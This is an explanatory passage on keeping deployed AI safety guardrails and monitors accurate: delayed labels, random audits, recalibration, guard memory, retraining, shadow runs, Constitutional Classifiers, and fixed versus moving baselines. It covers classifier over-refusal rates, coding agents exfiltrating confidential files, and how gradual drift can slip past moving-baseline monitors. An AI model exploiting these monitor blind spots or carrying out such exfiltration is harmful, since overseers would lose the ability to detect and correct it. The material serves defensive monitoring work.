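Adaptive conformal inference requires the operator to learn the outcome every time. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that labels usually don't arrive in real time, so a guard's accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without any visible sign. Recent theoretical work models these limits on feedback. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers reviewers who can track only a limited number of cases at once, so some feedback never arrives. In the model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), answers that the system accepts produce no feedback, and the rest go to experts, whose queue is limited.

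Late labels can make the threshold overshoot. Suppose a change in traffic raises the hospital's false-positive rate to 10%, and reviewers confirm 200 acceptable replies a day, but a week late. The first day's labels push the level below zero, and the guardrail stops flagging anything. Labels from the other six days arrive later and push the level down to about −62%. Correct passes then raise it by one percentage point a day, so the guardrail flags nothing for about two months. With immediate labels, the level could not have fallen below −0.5%. The hospital could set a floor under the level, but the guarantee would no longer apply as stated.

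Much of the feedback consists of complaints, and people complain about the mistakes they notice. A nurse notices when a reply is blocked, but a parent who gets a wrong dose will probably believe it. Suppose software adjusts the threshold to keep false positives at 1% of acceptable replies, and counts every block as correct unless the user complains. If only one in ten wrongly blocked users complains, the true false-positive rate will settle at about 10%. An operator who adjusts the threshold by hand may instead loosen the guardrail too far, because most complaints are about blocks and few are about misses.

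Blocked outputs are a particular problem because often nobody checks them. If the software counts every pass as correct and ignores every block, it never records a false alarm, so the level only rises. If the level starts at 1%, the guardrail would be blocking half of all acceptable replies after about 13,700 of them, which the health chatbot writes in 20 minutes.

A detector's mistakes are harder to spot when the operator retrains it on its own verdicts. If the guardrail wrongly blocks most replies about methadone, most of the new training examples that mention methadone will be labelled as violations. The new detector will probably repeat the error with more confidence.

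### Random audits

An operator can avoid this by choosing outputs for review at random, regardless of what the guardrail decided. The hospital's reviewers can read a blocked reply as long as the software has kept it, whereas a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

In the first section's example, the guardrail blocks 10,890 replies a day. If reviewers read a random 200 of them, they would find about 183 acceptable. That sample is enough to estimate the false-positive rate at 1%, give or take 0.04 percentage points. To find the much rarer misses, the hospital could read one in ten of the passed replies that scored just below the threshold and one in 10,000 of the others. To keep the estimate unbiased, it would count each reply read from the first group as ten and each from the second as 10,000.

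*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to update a threshold. For each input, the system either gives a verdict or, at random, asks for the correct label instead. It never learns whether its verdicts were right, but from each label it can work out how every candidate threshold would have performed on that input. It increasingly favours the thresholds that would have done best. If the chance of a check is 5%, it counts each result 20 times.

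Skalse and colleagues tested their method on a small classifier that sorts users' requests into "safe" or one of 13 kinds of risk, and returns a set of plausible labels. The classifier was right 79% of the time on ordinary requests and 59% of the time on requests reworded to disguise their purpose. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets for the same coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right label). They call the difference in size "surprisingly small", given that their method received only about 5% of the labels.

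This is good evidence that random audits can replace complete feedback, but the classifier was too weak to make a useful guardrail. In one test on the disguised requests, the sets averaged three labels and still left out the right one about a quarter of the time. An operator also can't decide whether to block a request based only on a set that contains both "safe" and a kind of risk. The mathematical guarantee is loose, too. With 32 candidate thresholds and the 8,584 ordinary requests in the test, it ensures only that coverage is no more than 23 percentage points below the operator's setting, although actual coverage was higher than that minimum.

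### Recalibrating on fresh data

A random sample of all replies can also provide a fresh calibration set. If the hospital labels 200 replies a day, it can base the threshold on the latest 999 acceptable ones and replace the whole set every five days. A longer window would change more slowly but would include weekends, when the questions may differ.

Reusing the old labels would take less work. After a drift alarm, Leong tried to give more weight to old calibration examples that resembled the new traffic. The weights came from a simple model trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, using the long list of numbers that each guard computes for an input. For three of the four guards, this failed without any error message. The lists contained so much detail that the model could separate old from new perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight, which had the same effect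 as not reweighting them at all.

Compressing each list to 32 numbers raised coverage on one type of shift by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong didn't remeasure coverage on the other types, so an operator who reweights old examples should check the weights and label at least a small fresh sample.

### Adding to the guard's prompt or memory

When no threshold can separate a new kind of dosing error from ordinary replies, the operator can write new instructions for a guard model that accepts them.

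*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns users' reports of mistakes into a memory for a guard that otherwise stays the same. A larger language model rewrites the reports as general rules, such as one that lets professionals in confidential jobs share public information. Where similar cases have received different verdicts, the system adds narrower rules. For each new case, it adds the most relevant rules to the guard's prompt.

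One mistaken report could create a bad rule that affects many later cases. The system therefore counts how often each general rule has proved right ($s$) and wrong ($c$), and uses the rule only if a cautious estimate of its reliability is high enough. The estimate is a low quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+c$. At the 5% quantile, for example, a rule that has been right once and never wrong scores 22%, while one that has been right ten times and never wrong scores 76%.

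The researchers simulated several days of use on two tests of privacy norms and one of harmful behaviour by AI agents. The table gives average F1 scores for the last day, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard.

| | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| General rules only (ReasoningBank, an earlier method) | 93.6% | 85.7% |
| LiSA without the reliability check | 95.9% | 85.4% |
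| LiSA | 96.2% | 91.7% |

The reliability check prevents more than half of the damage from wrong reports. It makes almost no difference when every report is correct, so an operator who tested only with correct reports might leave it out.

Real reports would probably be less helpful than the simulated ones. The simulated reports covered the guard's mistakes in both directions, including harmful cases it had let through, which users often don't notice. The wrong reports were also random, whereas real complaints tend to be biased in one direction. If most of the hospital's reports came from nurses annoyed by blocks, rules that permit more would gain support faster than rules that forbid more. Kim and colleagues allow a stricter reliability requirement for permissive rules, which would be sensible here.

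Some guards give a verdict without a score, so the operator has no threshold to move. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes searching for a guard prompt that passes as many harmless requests as possible, while a statistical test on labelled examples limits the share of harmful ones it misses. The test has to allow for the number of prompts tried, because if the hospital tried 20 and kept whichever one passed, a poor prompt might get through by luck. As calculated earlier, catching 29 dosing errors out of 29 gives 95% confidence that a guard misses at most one in ten. Dividing the 5% risk among the 20 prompts raises the requirement to 57 out of 57.

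### Retraining, and what the guard forgets

Retraining a detector to handle something new can damage what it already does well. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with a guard for short customer questions that they developed with the toll-road company Transurban. The guard is based on GPT-2, a small, old language model. It is updated when it receives an unfamiliar input, meaning one that is farther from both the average safe example and the average unsafe one than 99% of its training data.

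The researchers tested the guard on ten known methods of disguising harmful requests. It identified unfamiliar inputs with an F1 of 96.1%, described in the paper's abstract as 96% accuracy. It then learned from one example at a time and was tested on 50 others of the same kind. It reached its best performance after a median of two updates, though one kind of disguise took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four.

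The guard forgot little when the updates used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. Its F1 on familiar requests stayed at about 85%. When the researchers retrained all the parameters instead, F1 was lower, between 80.0% and 80.1% after each of the ten kinds of disguise, though the guard caught all the disguised requests. The fully retrained guard may have learned to flag nearly every request. Flagging all 954 familiar requests, 640 of which were unsafe, would give an F1 of 80.3%.

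Even 85% may be too low for use. If precision and recall were both 85%, the guard would wrongly flag about 30% of safe requests.

The test was also narrow. Every unfamiliar input was harmful, so a guard could do well by treating anything unfamiliar as unsafe. Such a guard might block every question from nurses who started using a new abbreviation. Unfamiliar inputs were unusually common, at about half the test set. The reported scores imply that the guard mistook about 3.5% of familiar requests for unfamiliar ones. At that rate, if only one request in a thousand were of a new kind, familiar requests would trigger about 97% of the updates.

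In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues reset the guard before each new kind of disguise. They then trained one guard on all ten kinds, one after another, and it detected every test example. But they tested each kind right after training on it, so it's unclear whether the guard could still detect the first kind after learning the tenth. An operator who retrains a guard repeatedly should rerun all the earlier tests after each update and report false positives and recall separately.

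### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new guardrail checks live traffic and the operator records its verdicts, but the old guardrail still controls what users see. The operator can then compare the two guardrails' verdicts on each reply. If they differ on 0.5% of the health chatbot's million daily replies, any difference in accuracy comes from those 5,000. Reviewers will learn much more about which guardrail is better by reading a random 200 of those than by reading 200 drawn from all replies.

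A shadow run can also reveal simple failures. Leong found that three reasoning models used as monitors gave no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens (word fragments), because they reached the limit before answering. Software that replaces a missing score with a default would hide this failure. But a shadow run can't show how users will respond to the new guardrail, since they never see its blocks. It also doesn't solve the labelling problem, because two guardrails can miss the same bad reply.

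### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic used a shadow run to test an improved version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The prototype had refused too many harmless requests, so the developers greatly expanded the list of harmless content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the improved version refused an extra 0.38% (about 19) of 5,000 randomly sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

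*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the 2025 system, which had one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply. The reply classifier couldn't see the request. The researchers replaced both with a single classifier that reads the reply in context, but this needed 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic first and passed only about 10% of it to the larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because a flag led to a second check, not a refusal.

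The final version uses a first stage that needs even less compute, a probe that reads the main model's internal activity while the model generates text. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The older design in the table is a more recent implementation of the 2025 system.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
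|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% and describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The new design clearly accounts for the saving in compute, but not for most of the drop in refusals, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it. The drop from that rate is about a third. The 0.38% and 0.05% also aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of individual queries.

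The final version refused slightly more than the two designs before it. But testers paid to look for weaknesses found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate they would have found about four, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the first two designs so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But on Anthropic's live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

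Anthropic later accepted far more false alarms for a more capable model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately widened the "safety margin", its term for the harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Many blocked requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused, which made a wrong block less harmful. Anthropic also judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Under the cost formula, both are reasons for a lower threshold.

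Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work that could also be misused, such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that many biologists had been blocked unnecessarily. It doesn't show how many more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic could estimate that only by testing the revised classifiers on requests already known to be harmful.

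## What is lost when a baseline follows recent behaviour?

With a reference window that always covers the last 30 days, the hospital does not have to update its baseline by hand. When users start asking different questions, the new pattern becomes normal within weeks and the alarms stop. The alarms also stop if the change came from a faulty update that made the guardrail worse. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between a fixed reference, which flags legitimate change, and a moving one, which can come to treat harmful change as normal. The paper studies groups of AI agents, but the same statistics apply to a guardrail's block rate.

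### Agents that have to keep learning

The simulation had five agents, each combining OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with its own database of stored answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The answers to the other ten could change at any step, with a probability of 4%. Each agent started with the answers to ten questions and could learn the rest only by asking the other agents.

Agents that kept their first answer to each question soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, no better than chance. Agents that gave more weight to recent memories did much better, so constant change in the agents' answers was a sign that they were working properly.

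To monitor the group, the researchers measured how much the agents' answers differed between steps and reduced the differences to one number per step. They calculated fixed Shewhart limits for that number from steps 100 to 300, and moving limits from the latest 200 steps. After step 300, the number drifted below the fixed limits and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. It stayed mostly within the moving limits.

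This is a clear example of fixed limits failing, but it comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how often they would fail elsewhere. The researchers also calculated the numbers for all steps together after the run, so the value at step 400 depended partly on later answers. Live monitoring would have to set its scale from an early period, and Helm and colleagues warn that interference during that period would distort later measurements.

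### Why the alarm stops

Helm and colleagues explain the effect with a lemma about the "detection window". Suppose the monitored number shifts at time $t^*$ and stays at its new level, and the moving window covers $w$ steps. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate before the shift, then

$$P(\text{alarm at time } t) = \alpha \quad \text{for every } t \ge t^* + w$$

From that point on, the window contains only data from after the change. The chart measures how many standard deviations today's value lies from the window's mean, so adding three percentage points to every value, including today's, doesn't change the result, and a steady 5% looks as normal as a steady 2% did. With a 30-day window, three-sigma limits and values that follow a bell curve, the false-alarm rate at either level is about 0.6%, or one day in 160.

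The alarm can stop long before the window fills. For example, a chatbot's daily block rate might average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, then jump to 5% and stay there.

| Day after the jump | Mean of previous 30 days | Standard deviation | Upper limit | Alarm at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 3.5% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.74 | 4.3% | Yes |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.91 | 4.9% | Yes |
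| 4 | 2.3% | 1.04 | 5.4% | No |

By the fourth day, three new values have raised the mean slightly and doubled the standard deviation, so 5% falls within the limits. If the hospital had fixed the limits at 0.5% and 3.5%, the alarm would go off almost every day while the rate stayed at 5%.

Which behaviour is better depends on the cause of the rise. The hospital may have given its poisons unit access to the chatbot, increasing questions about overdoses from 5% to 20% of the traffic. If the guardrail has always blocked 21% of replies to these questions and 1% of the rest, the overall rate rises from 2% to 5% even though the guardrail works as before. The fixed limits would then raise an alarm every day over the staff's normal work. But if a faulty guard update had caused the same rise, the moving limits would stop raising alarms after three days, while the guardrail kept wrongly blocking an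 extra 3,000 of every 100,000 replies.

The alarm stops early mainly because the limits widen. Under Helm and colleagues' approximation, which treats the standard deviation as unchanged, the alarm would last 15 days. But the standard deviation grows with the jump, so a bigger jump, even to 50%, wouldn't make the alarm last longer than three days. In the third week after the jump to 5%, the upper limit reaches about 8.6%, so a second fault could push the block rate to 8% without setting off an alarm. Once the window contains only new values, the lower limit is 3.5%, so repairing the fault would set off an alarm.

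An operator can keep much harmful change out of a moving baseline by leaving flagged days out of the window until someone has explained them. The limits then stay where they were, and the alarm continues. This doesn't help when the change is too gradual to set off an alarm, and Helm and colleagues show that a moving baseline can absorb that kind of change too. CUSUM has the same weakness if its mean and standard deviation come from a moving window.

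### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The lemma assumes that, when nothing is wrong, the monitored values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation breaks this assumption, since the group's number kept drifting as the agents learned. Xie considers even the weaker assumption of exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, partly because the documents a system retrieves keep changing. The lemma's main conclusion probably still holds, because a constant added to every value cancels out whether or not the values are independent, but the figure of one false alarm in 160 days no longer holds.

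Helm and colleagues prove that moving limits can miss harmful drift, under further assumptions about how that drift affects the monitored number. They also prove that fixed limits raise false alarms after a large enough legitimate change. In describing the trade-off, they also say that fixed limits detect harmful drift, but their proof doesn't cover this claim, and it can't be true in general because some harmful changes don't change the block rate. Moving limits can also raise false alarms, as the poisons unit would have set them off for three days.

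The wider claim, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and detect harmful change by every possible adversary, is a conjecture. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives some support for it in the case of monitors that use only a system's own records. If a harmless history and a harmful one leave the same record, the monitor must classify both the same way and will be wrong about one of them. The argument is valid, but it applies only if two such histories exist. Extra observations or a clearer definition of the goal can rule that out, so the most promising remedies give the monitor new information.

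### A fixed and a moving reference together

The hospital could run both kinds of limits and compare the results.

| Fixed limits | Moving limits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A large recent change |
| Alarm | No alarm | An older or gradual change that has entered the moving baseline |
| No alarm | Alarm | A return towards the starting level, or a change that is small by the standards of the original window |
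| No alarm | No alarm | No detectable change in this measure |

After the jump to 5%, only the fixed limits would raise an alarm from the fourth day onward. Staff would know that the rate had settled at a new level but would still have to find out whether that level was acceptable.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, tested two monitors on simulated agents that gradually moved from low-risk tools to riskier but permitted ones. One monitor compared the agents' recent behaviour with a rolling history, and the other used a snapshot of the first 50 steps. The rolling monitor's score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by the end of the 300 steps as the history filled with the new behaviour. The snapshot monitor's score kept rising and ended at 0.217. The two scores use different formulas, so their trends are more informative than their levels.

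This is direct evidence that a rolling reference can miss a change, though the comparison used only one random seed. None of the scenarios included legitimate change, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the snapshot would cause.

Comparing two baselines is of limited use if both move. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, compares each run with a 7-day baseline to catch sudden drops in quality. To catch slow erosion, it also compares the 7-day baseline with a 30-day one and issues a warning if the quality score has fallen by at least one point. If the hospital applied the second check to its block rate, the gap would be 2.3 percentage points a week after the jump, 1 point after 20 days and zero after 30. With a one-point margin, the warning would last much longer than the three-sigma alarm because the margin doesn't widen, but it would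 still end after 20 days.

A fixed reference can also become too old to use. *What Changed?* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a sliding window with a fixed one and distinguishes a change in the inputs alone from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If the inputs in the two windows barely overlap, it returns a third verdict, "incomparable". A small measured difference is then no evidence that the system still works as before. The hospital would reach this point if most questions concerned medicines that nobody had asked about in the first month.

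### A cap on total movement

The hospital therefore has to replace its fixed reference occasionally, and small losses can add up over several replacements. If the check allows each monthly update to lose one percentage point of recall from the previous version, a guardrail that starts at 90% could fall to 78% in a year without ever failing the check. A cap on the total loss since an approved starting point would prevent this.

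Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for diagnostic software. An update could be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on another. In one simulation, the proposed updates gradually got worse. When the approval policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, average sensitivity (recall) fell from 79% to 72%. Policies that compared each update with every approved version kept it at about 78%.

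Comparing updates only with the first version worked equally well in that simulation. It did worse in another, where the proposals improved at first and then alternated between decline and recovery, because an update could lose earlier gains and still beat the original. Sensitivity ended at 75%, compared with 80% under the policies that checked every approved version.

The stricter policies delayed some good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, their average sensitivity over the whole run was about 75–76%, compared with 77% for the policy that checked only the latest version. The stricter policies also failed when conditions changed so much that a worse update temporarily looked better. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic checks in between.

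Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a formula for the total loss. Each new reference has to pass a "bridge test" against the old one on fresh data, with a permitted loss of $\rho_k$ at replacement $k$. The version in use may be at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the current reference. After $K$ replacements, and with high probability, the total loss since the original is at most

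$$\varepsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k$$

If $\varepsilon$ is two percentage points and each of three replacements may lose one point, the guardrail can be at most five points worse than the original. The permitted loss grows with every replacement, so the hospital would also need to cap the total loss. The losses add up only if every test uses the same measure and mix of cases, which is difficult when the users have changed.

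Lonkar's simulation tested the rule for accepting individual updates, so it provides no evidence about a series of replacements. The rule accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 comparisons to test each update and another 5,000 to check the evaluator, it accepted only 53–76% of the beneficial ones. With 20,000 of each, it accepted nearly all of them. The simulated scores were extremely noisy, so a real guardrail might need fewer comparisons. If the hospital's reviewers could do 200 comparisons a day, 5,000 would take 25 days.

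Capping the block rate itself would take much less work. The hospital could let the 30-day average move freely between 1% and 3% and require someone's approval for it to leave that range. After the jump to 5%, the average would reach 3% in ten days, and a person would have to investigate even though the three-sigma alarm had stopped.

### Labels as an outside anchor

A cap limits how far a baseline can move, but the hospital needs labelled replies to find out whether the move was harmful. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested monitors without labels on systems that make risk decisions, such as fraud detection. When the inputs stayed the same but the right answers changed, the monitors detected none of the changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares a model's errors on new labelled cases with its original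 error rate, and ignores changes that don't make the errors much worse.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a counterexample to Helm and colleagues' conjecture. It runs two monitors in parallel. The first uses only the inputs. When the mix of inputs changes, the software gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The second monitor uses labels to check whether the model's errors are still normal after this adjustment.

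The second monitor turns each labelled case into a conformal p-value. If the errors follow their usual pattern, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor keeps a running product that starts at 1 and tends to grow when the p-values become uneven. Raising an alarm when the product reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false one to at most 1%, provided the adjustment for the new inputs is correct. An alarm from the second monitor alone suggests that the right answers have changed. If the first monitor has also detected a change, the new inputs are probably too different from the calibration examples for the adjustment to work.

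On medical spending data, a standard monitor raised needless alarms after a harmless change in the people surveyed, but the adjusted monitor did not. On three datasets where the right answers changed, the adjusted monitor needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the problem, compared with 537 to 803 for the method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Under a looser limit on false alarms, this advantage in detection speed mostly disappeared on two of the three datasets.

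The adjusted monitor avoids part of the trade-off because its baseline follows the mix of inputs but keeps the labelled examples fixed. With a similar design, the hospital could adjust to an increase in questions about overdoses and still detect a rise in wrong verdicts on them.

The conjecture remains open, because Prinster and colleagues didn't test gradual harmful change by an adversary. They also tested their method on tabular and image data, not text from language models. The method needs a label for every case it checks, so the hospital would have to apply it to a random sample of replies. The sample should also include some old replies, to reveal any drift in the reviewers' standard.

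### Measuring more than the block rate

Measuring more signals can help to separate harmful from harmless change. In another of Fernandez's scenarios, the agents kept to roughly the same tools but delegated work through increasingly long chains. The monitor with the frozen snapshot measured the length of these chains, and its score reached 0.389. The rolling monitor measured only tool use and ended at 0.201. Most of this gap came from measuring chain length, so it is weak evidence for or against keeping the reference fixed.

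Monitoring more signals also produces more false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for moderating toxic content, uses seven monitors and adapts the system if any of them exceeds its threshold. If each monitor had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, almost 7% of checks would trigger a needless adaptation.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a more targeted signal. It estimates whether each verdict from a safety classifier is correct, counts doubtful "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, and compares the counts with those from an initial period without drift. This could reveal a rise in misses even if the block rate stays at 2%, as long as the estimates remain reliable for the new kind of content. Helm and colleagues expect that monitors with access to an agent's reasoning or internal activity would still face the trade-off, but they leave the question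 open.

A monitor can also miss drift because the guardrail adapts too quickly. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes classifiers that adjust to a change before an outside detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm. Adaptive conformal inference could hide drift from the hospital in the same way. The paper's remedy is a monitor that reacts faster than the classifier adapts. Keeping the old threshold running in the background would also help, because it stays fixed and so wouldn't hide the drift.

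## Which limits should stay fixed, and who may change the others?

A baseline that follows recent behaviour can shift until harmful behaviour counts as normal, so an operator has reason to keep some limits fixed. Fixed limits have drawbacks too, and the hospital could never write an exact rule for every bad reply its chatbot might produce. Lawmakers face the same choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

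*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the effort that each requires. A rule usually takes more work to create, because someone has to settle its content in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because both the person deciding how to act and the judge who later reviews the act have to work out what it requires. Rules therefore suit situations that arise often and look alike. If the hospital spends 40 hours writing and testing a rule that saves a pharmacist one minute per case, it recovers that time after 2,400 cases. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A nurse who knows that every weight-based dose must come with a daily maximum can ask for one, but would not know to do so from a standard such as "replies should be responsible".

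A guard model that reads a written policy can apply a standard in seconds, so a rule saves less labour than it did when a person judged every case. But the model's verdicts are still hard to predict, and a few harmless documents can reverse them. The case for hard rules in a guardrail therefore rests more on predictability than on saving labour.

Hard rules suit exact data formats and forbidden actions, because software can recognise a payment card number or a command that deletes patient records, and the right response rarely depends on who is asking. Tone and advice need judgement, as do dual-use topics, where the same information can protect or harm people, such as the toxic dose of a medicine.

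Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. GOV.UK Chat's search for sixteen digits is a simple rule that catches reference numbers as well as card numbers. A more detailed rule could also test the final digit, which card issuers calculate from the others. Only about one random number in ten passes that test, so the chatbot would reject far fewer reference numbers, and the rule would still be deterministic. An operator should try refining a crude rule this way before replacing it with a model.

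The handover to a nurse when a toddler is hard to wake needs both a hard rule and a guard model. Parents describe the problem in many ways, and a list of phrases would miss "she just keeps flopping back". The hospital can put the most common phrases in the rule and have the guard model look for the rest.

### A hard rule that overrides a guard model

*Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a worked example from Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step jobs, combines a language model's judgment with fixed rules in a few lines of code. The model reads a user's post and returns "safe", "review" or "block", with a reason. Ordinary code then searches the post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words.

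In the sample run, the post praises a product and gives an email address for a special deal. The model returns "safe" because the post seems promotional but harmless. The code finds the address and changes the verdict to "block". The final record includes the override, the rule's reason, and, in brackets, the model's verdict and reasoning.

A hard rule in this design can only make the verdict stricter, so text that misleads the model can't undo a block triggered by the pattern match. But users then face the hard rules' wrong blocks as well as the model's.

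Keeping both verdicts makes it easy for the operator to study where the model and the rules disagree, but Temporal's code has two gaps. If the model has already returned "block", the code skips the hard rules, so the operator can't tell whether one would have matched. An operator who used the log to estimate how well the model recognises email addresses would see its misses but not its successes. The hard rules also run only after the model has answered, so a post gets no verdict if the model is unavailable. The hospital should run every hard rule on every reply, log each result separately, and decide in advance what happens when the guard model doesn't respond.

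### Where patterns fail

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) studies the limits of pattern rules for AI agents that run commands and use cloud services. The paper divides dangerous actions into two types. A lexical threat contains a recognizable string, such as the command that erases a whole disk. A semantic threat looks like a harmless action, and only its destination, content or purpose distinguishes it. For example, the same command can send routine usage data to the company's own server or secrets to a stranger's.

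Yang wrote an extra set of rules for cloud services and tested them on new examples. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but in three categories that depend on intent, the extra rules made no difference:

| Category | Original rules | With the extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data and databases | 29% | 29% |
| System monitoring | 59% | 59% |
| Software supply chain | 50% | 50% |

Four language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% overall, with almost no wrong blocks.

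Yang overstates the result by calling it a "negative proof" that rules cannot separate semantic threats from harmless actions. The experiment shows that one author's rules didn't help, and the general argument holds only for rules that check nothing but the surface of the command. A rule that compares the destination with a list of approved servers can separate many of these pairs, though not when an attacker misuses an approved server.

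The study is more useful as a guide to combining rules with a judge. In an earlier version of the system, consulting the judge on every action made it less accurate than the rules alone and raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the new version, the judge can change a verdict only when it is confident. On 630 separate actions, where the rules already did well, the new version cut missed threats from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false positives at 2.1%.

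The system also learns from the judge's verdicts. When the judge recognises a lexical threat, the software writes a new rule so that fewer cases need the judge in future. For semantic threats, it stores past cases for the judge to use. Storing every verdict raised accuracy by only two percentage points, while storing only those that a second judge confirmed raised it by 13. A reliability check similarly protected the LiSA guard's memory from mistaken reports. In a replay of recorded traffic, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the harder cases rose from 71% to 80%.

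Yang also reports that the system never blocked a harmless action outright in 45,000 actions. This is partly because the judge can escalate an action only as far as a warning or a human review. As a result, the system also doesn't automatically block harmful actions that only the judge detects.

### The same command, first allowed and then denied

A hard rule can do much more if the software keeps track of what has happened so far. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe such a system for coding agents, built at Google DeepMind with two American universities. One of their examples has three steps:

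| Step | Command | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload report.txt to an outside website | Allow |
| 2 | Copy a confidential inventory into report.txt | Allow |
| 3 | Upload report.txt to the same website | Deny |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a pattern match would treat them alike. Tether gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive". The copy in step 2 passes the inventory's label to the report, and a single rule forbids uploading anything that isn't public. The label would stay with the data through any number of further copies.

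Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system instead of predicting its effects from its wording. It records every file the command opens and every connection it attempts, while a local program holds outgoing messages. Tether then translates the record into 11 basic actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks each against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

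Policies can include other policies as requirements. With $S$ for the current labels and permissions and $a$ for the proposed action, the overall policy $\Pi$ allows the action only if

$$\Pi_{\text{local}}(S,a) = \text{allow} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pi_{\text{req},i}(S,a) = \text{allow for every } i$$

In the hospital, a ward could write the local policy and the chief pharmacist could write a required one. Sistla and colleagues make precise what it means for a hard rule to be fixed. They prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, that no local rule can get around a requirement. They also prove that adding permissive rules never cancels a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels and permissions unchanged.

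The researchers replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks and compared Tether with the language model that reviews commands in Anthropic's Claude Code. They ran that model with its default rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs wrongly flagged (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Claude Code's monitor, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
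| Claude Code's monitor, with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Tether missed none of the 344 attacks, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by running it on the benchmarks' own recordings, so the figures are probably better than a new user would get. The 344 attacks include only those in which Tether can model every action. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28% on one benchmark and 22% on the other required someone to judge content, for example whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. No system of this kind can catch those, and the researchers suggest adding a classifier for them.

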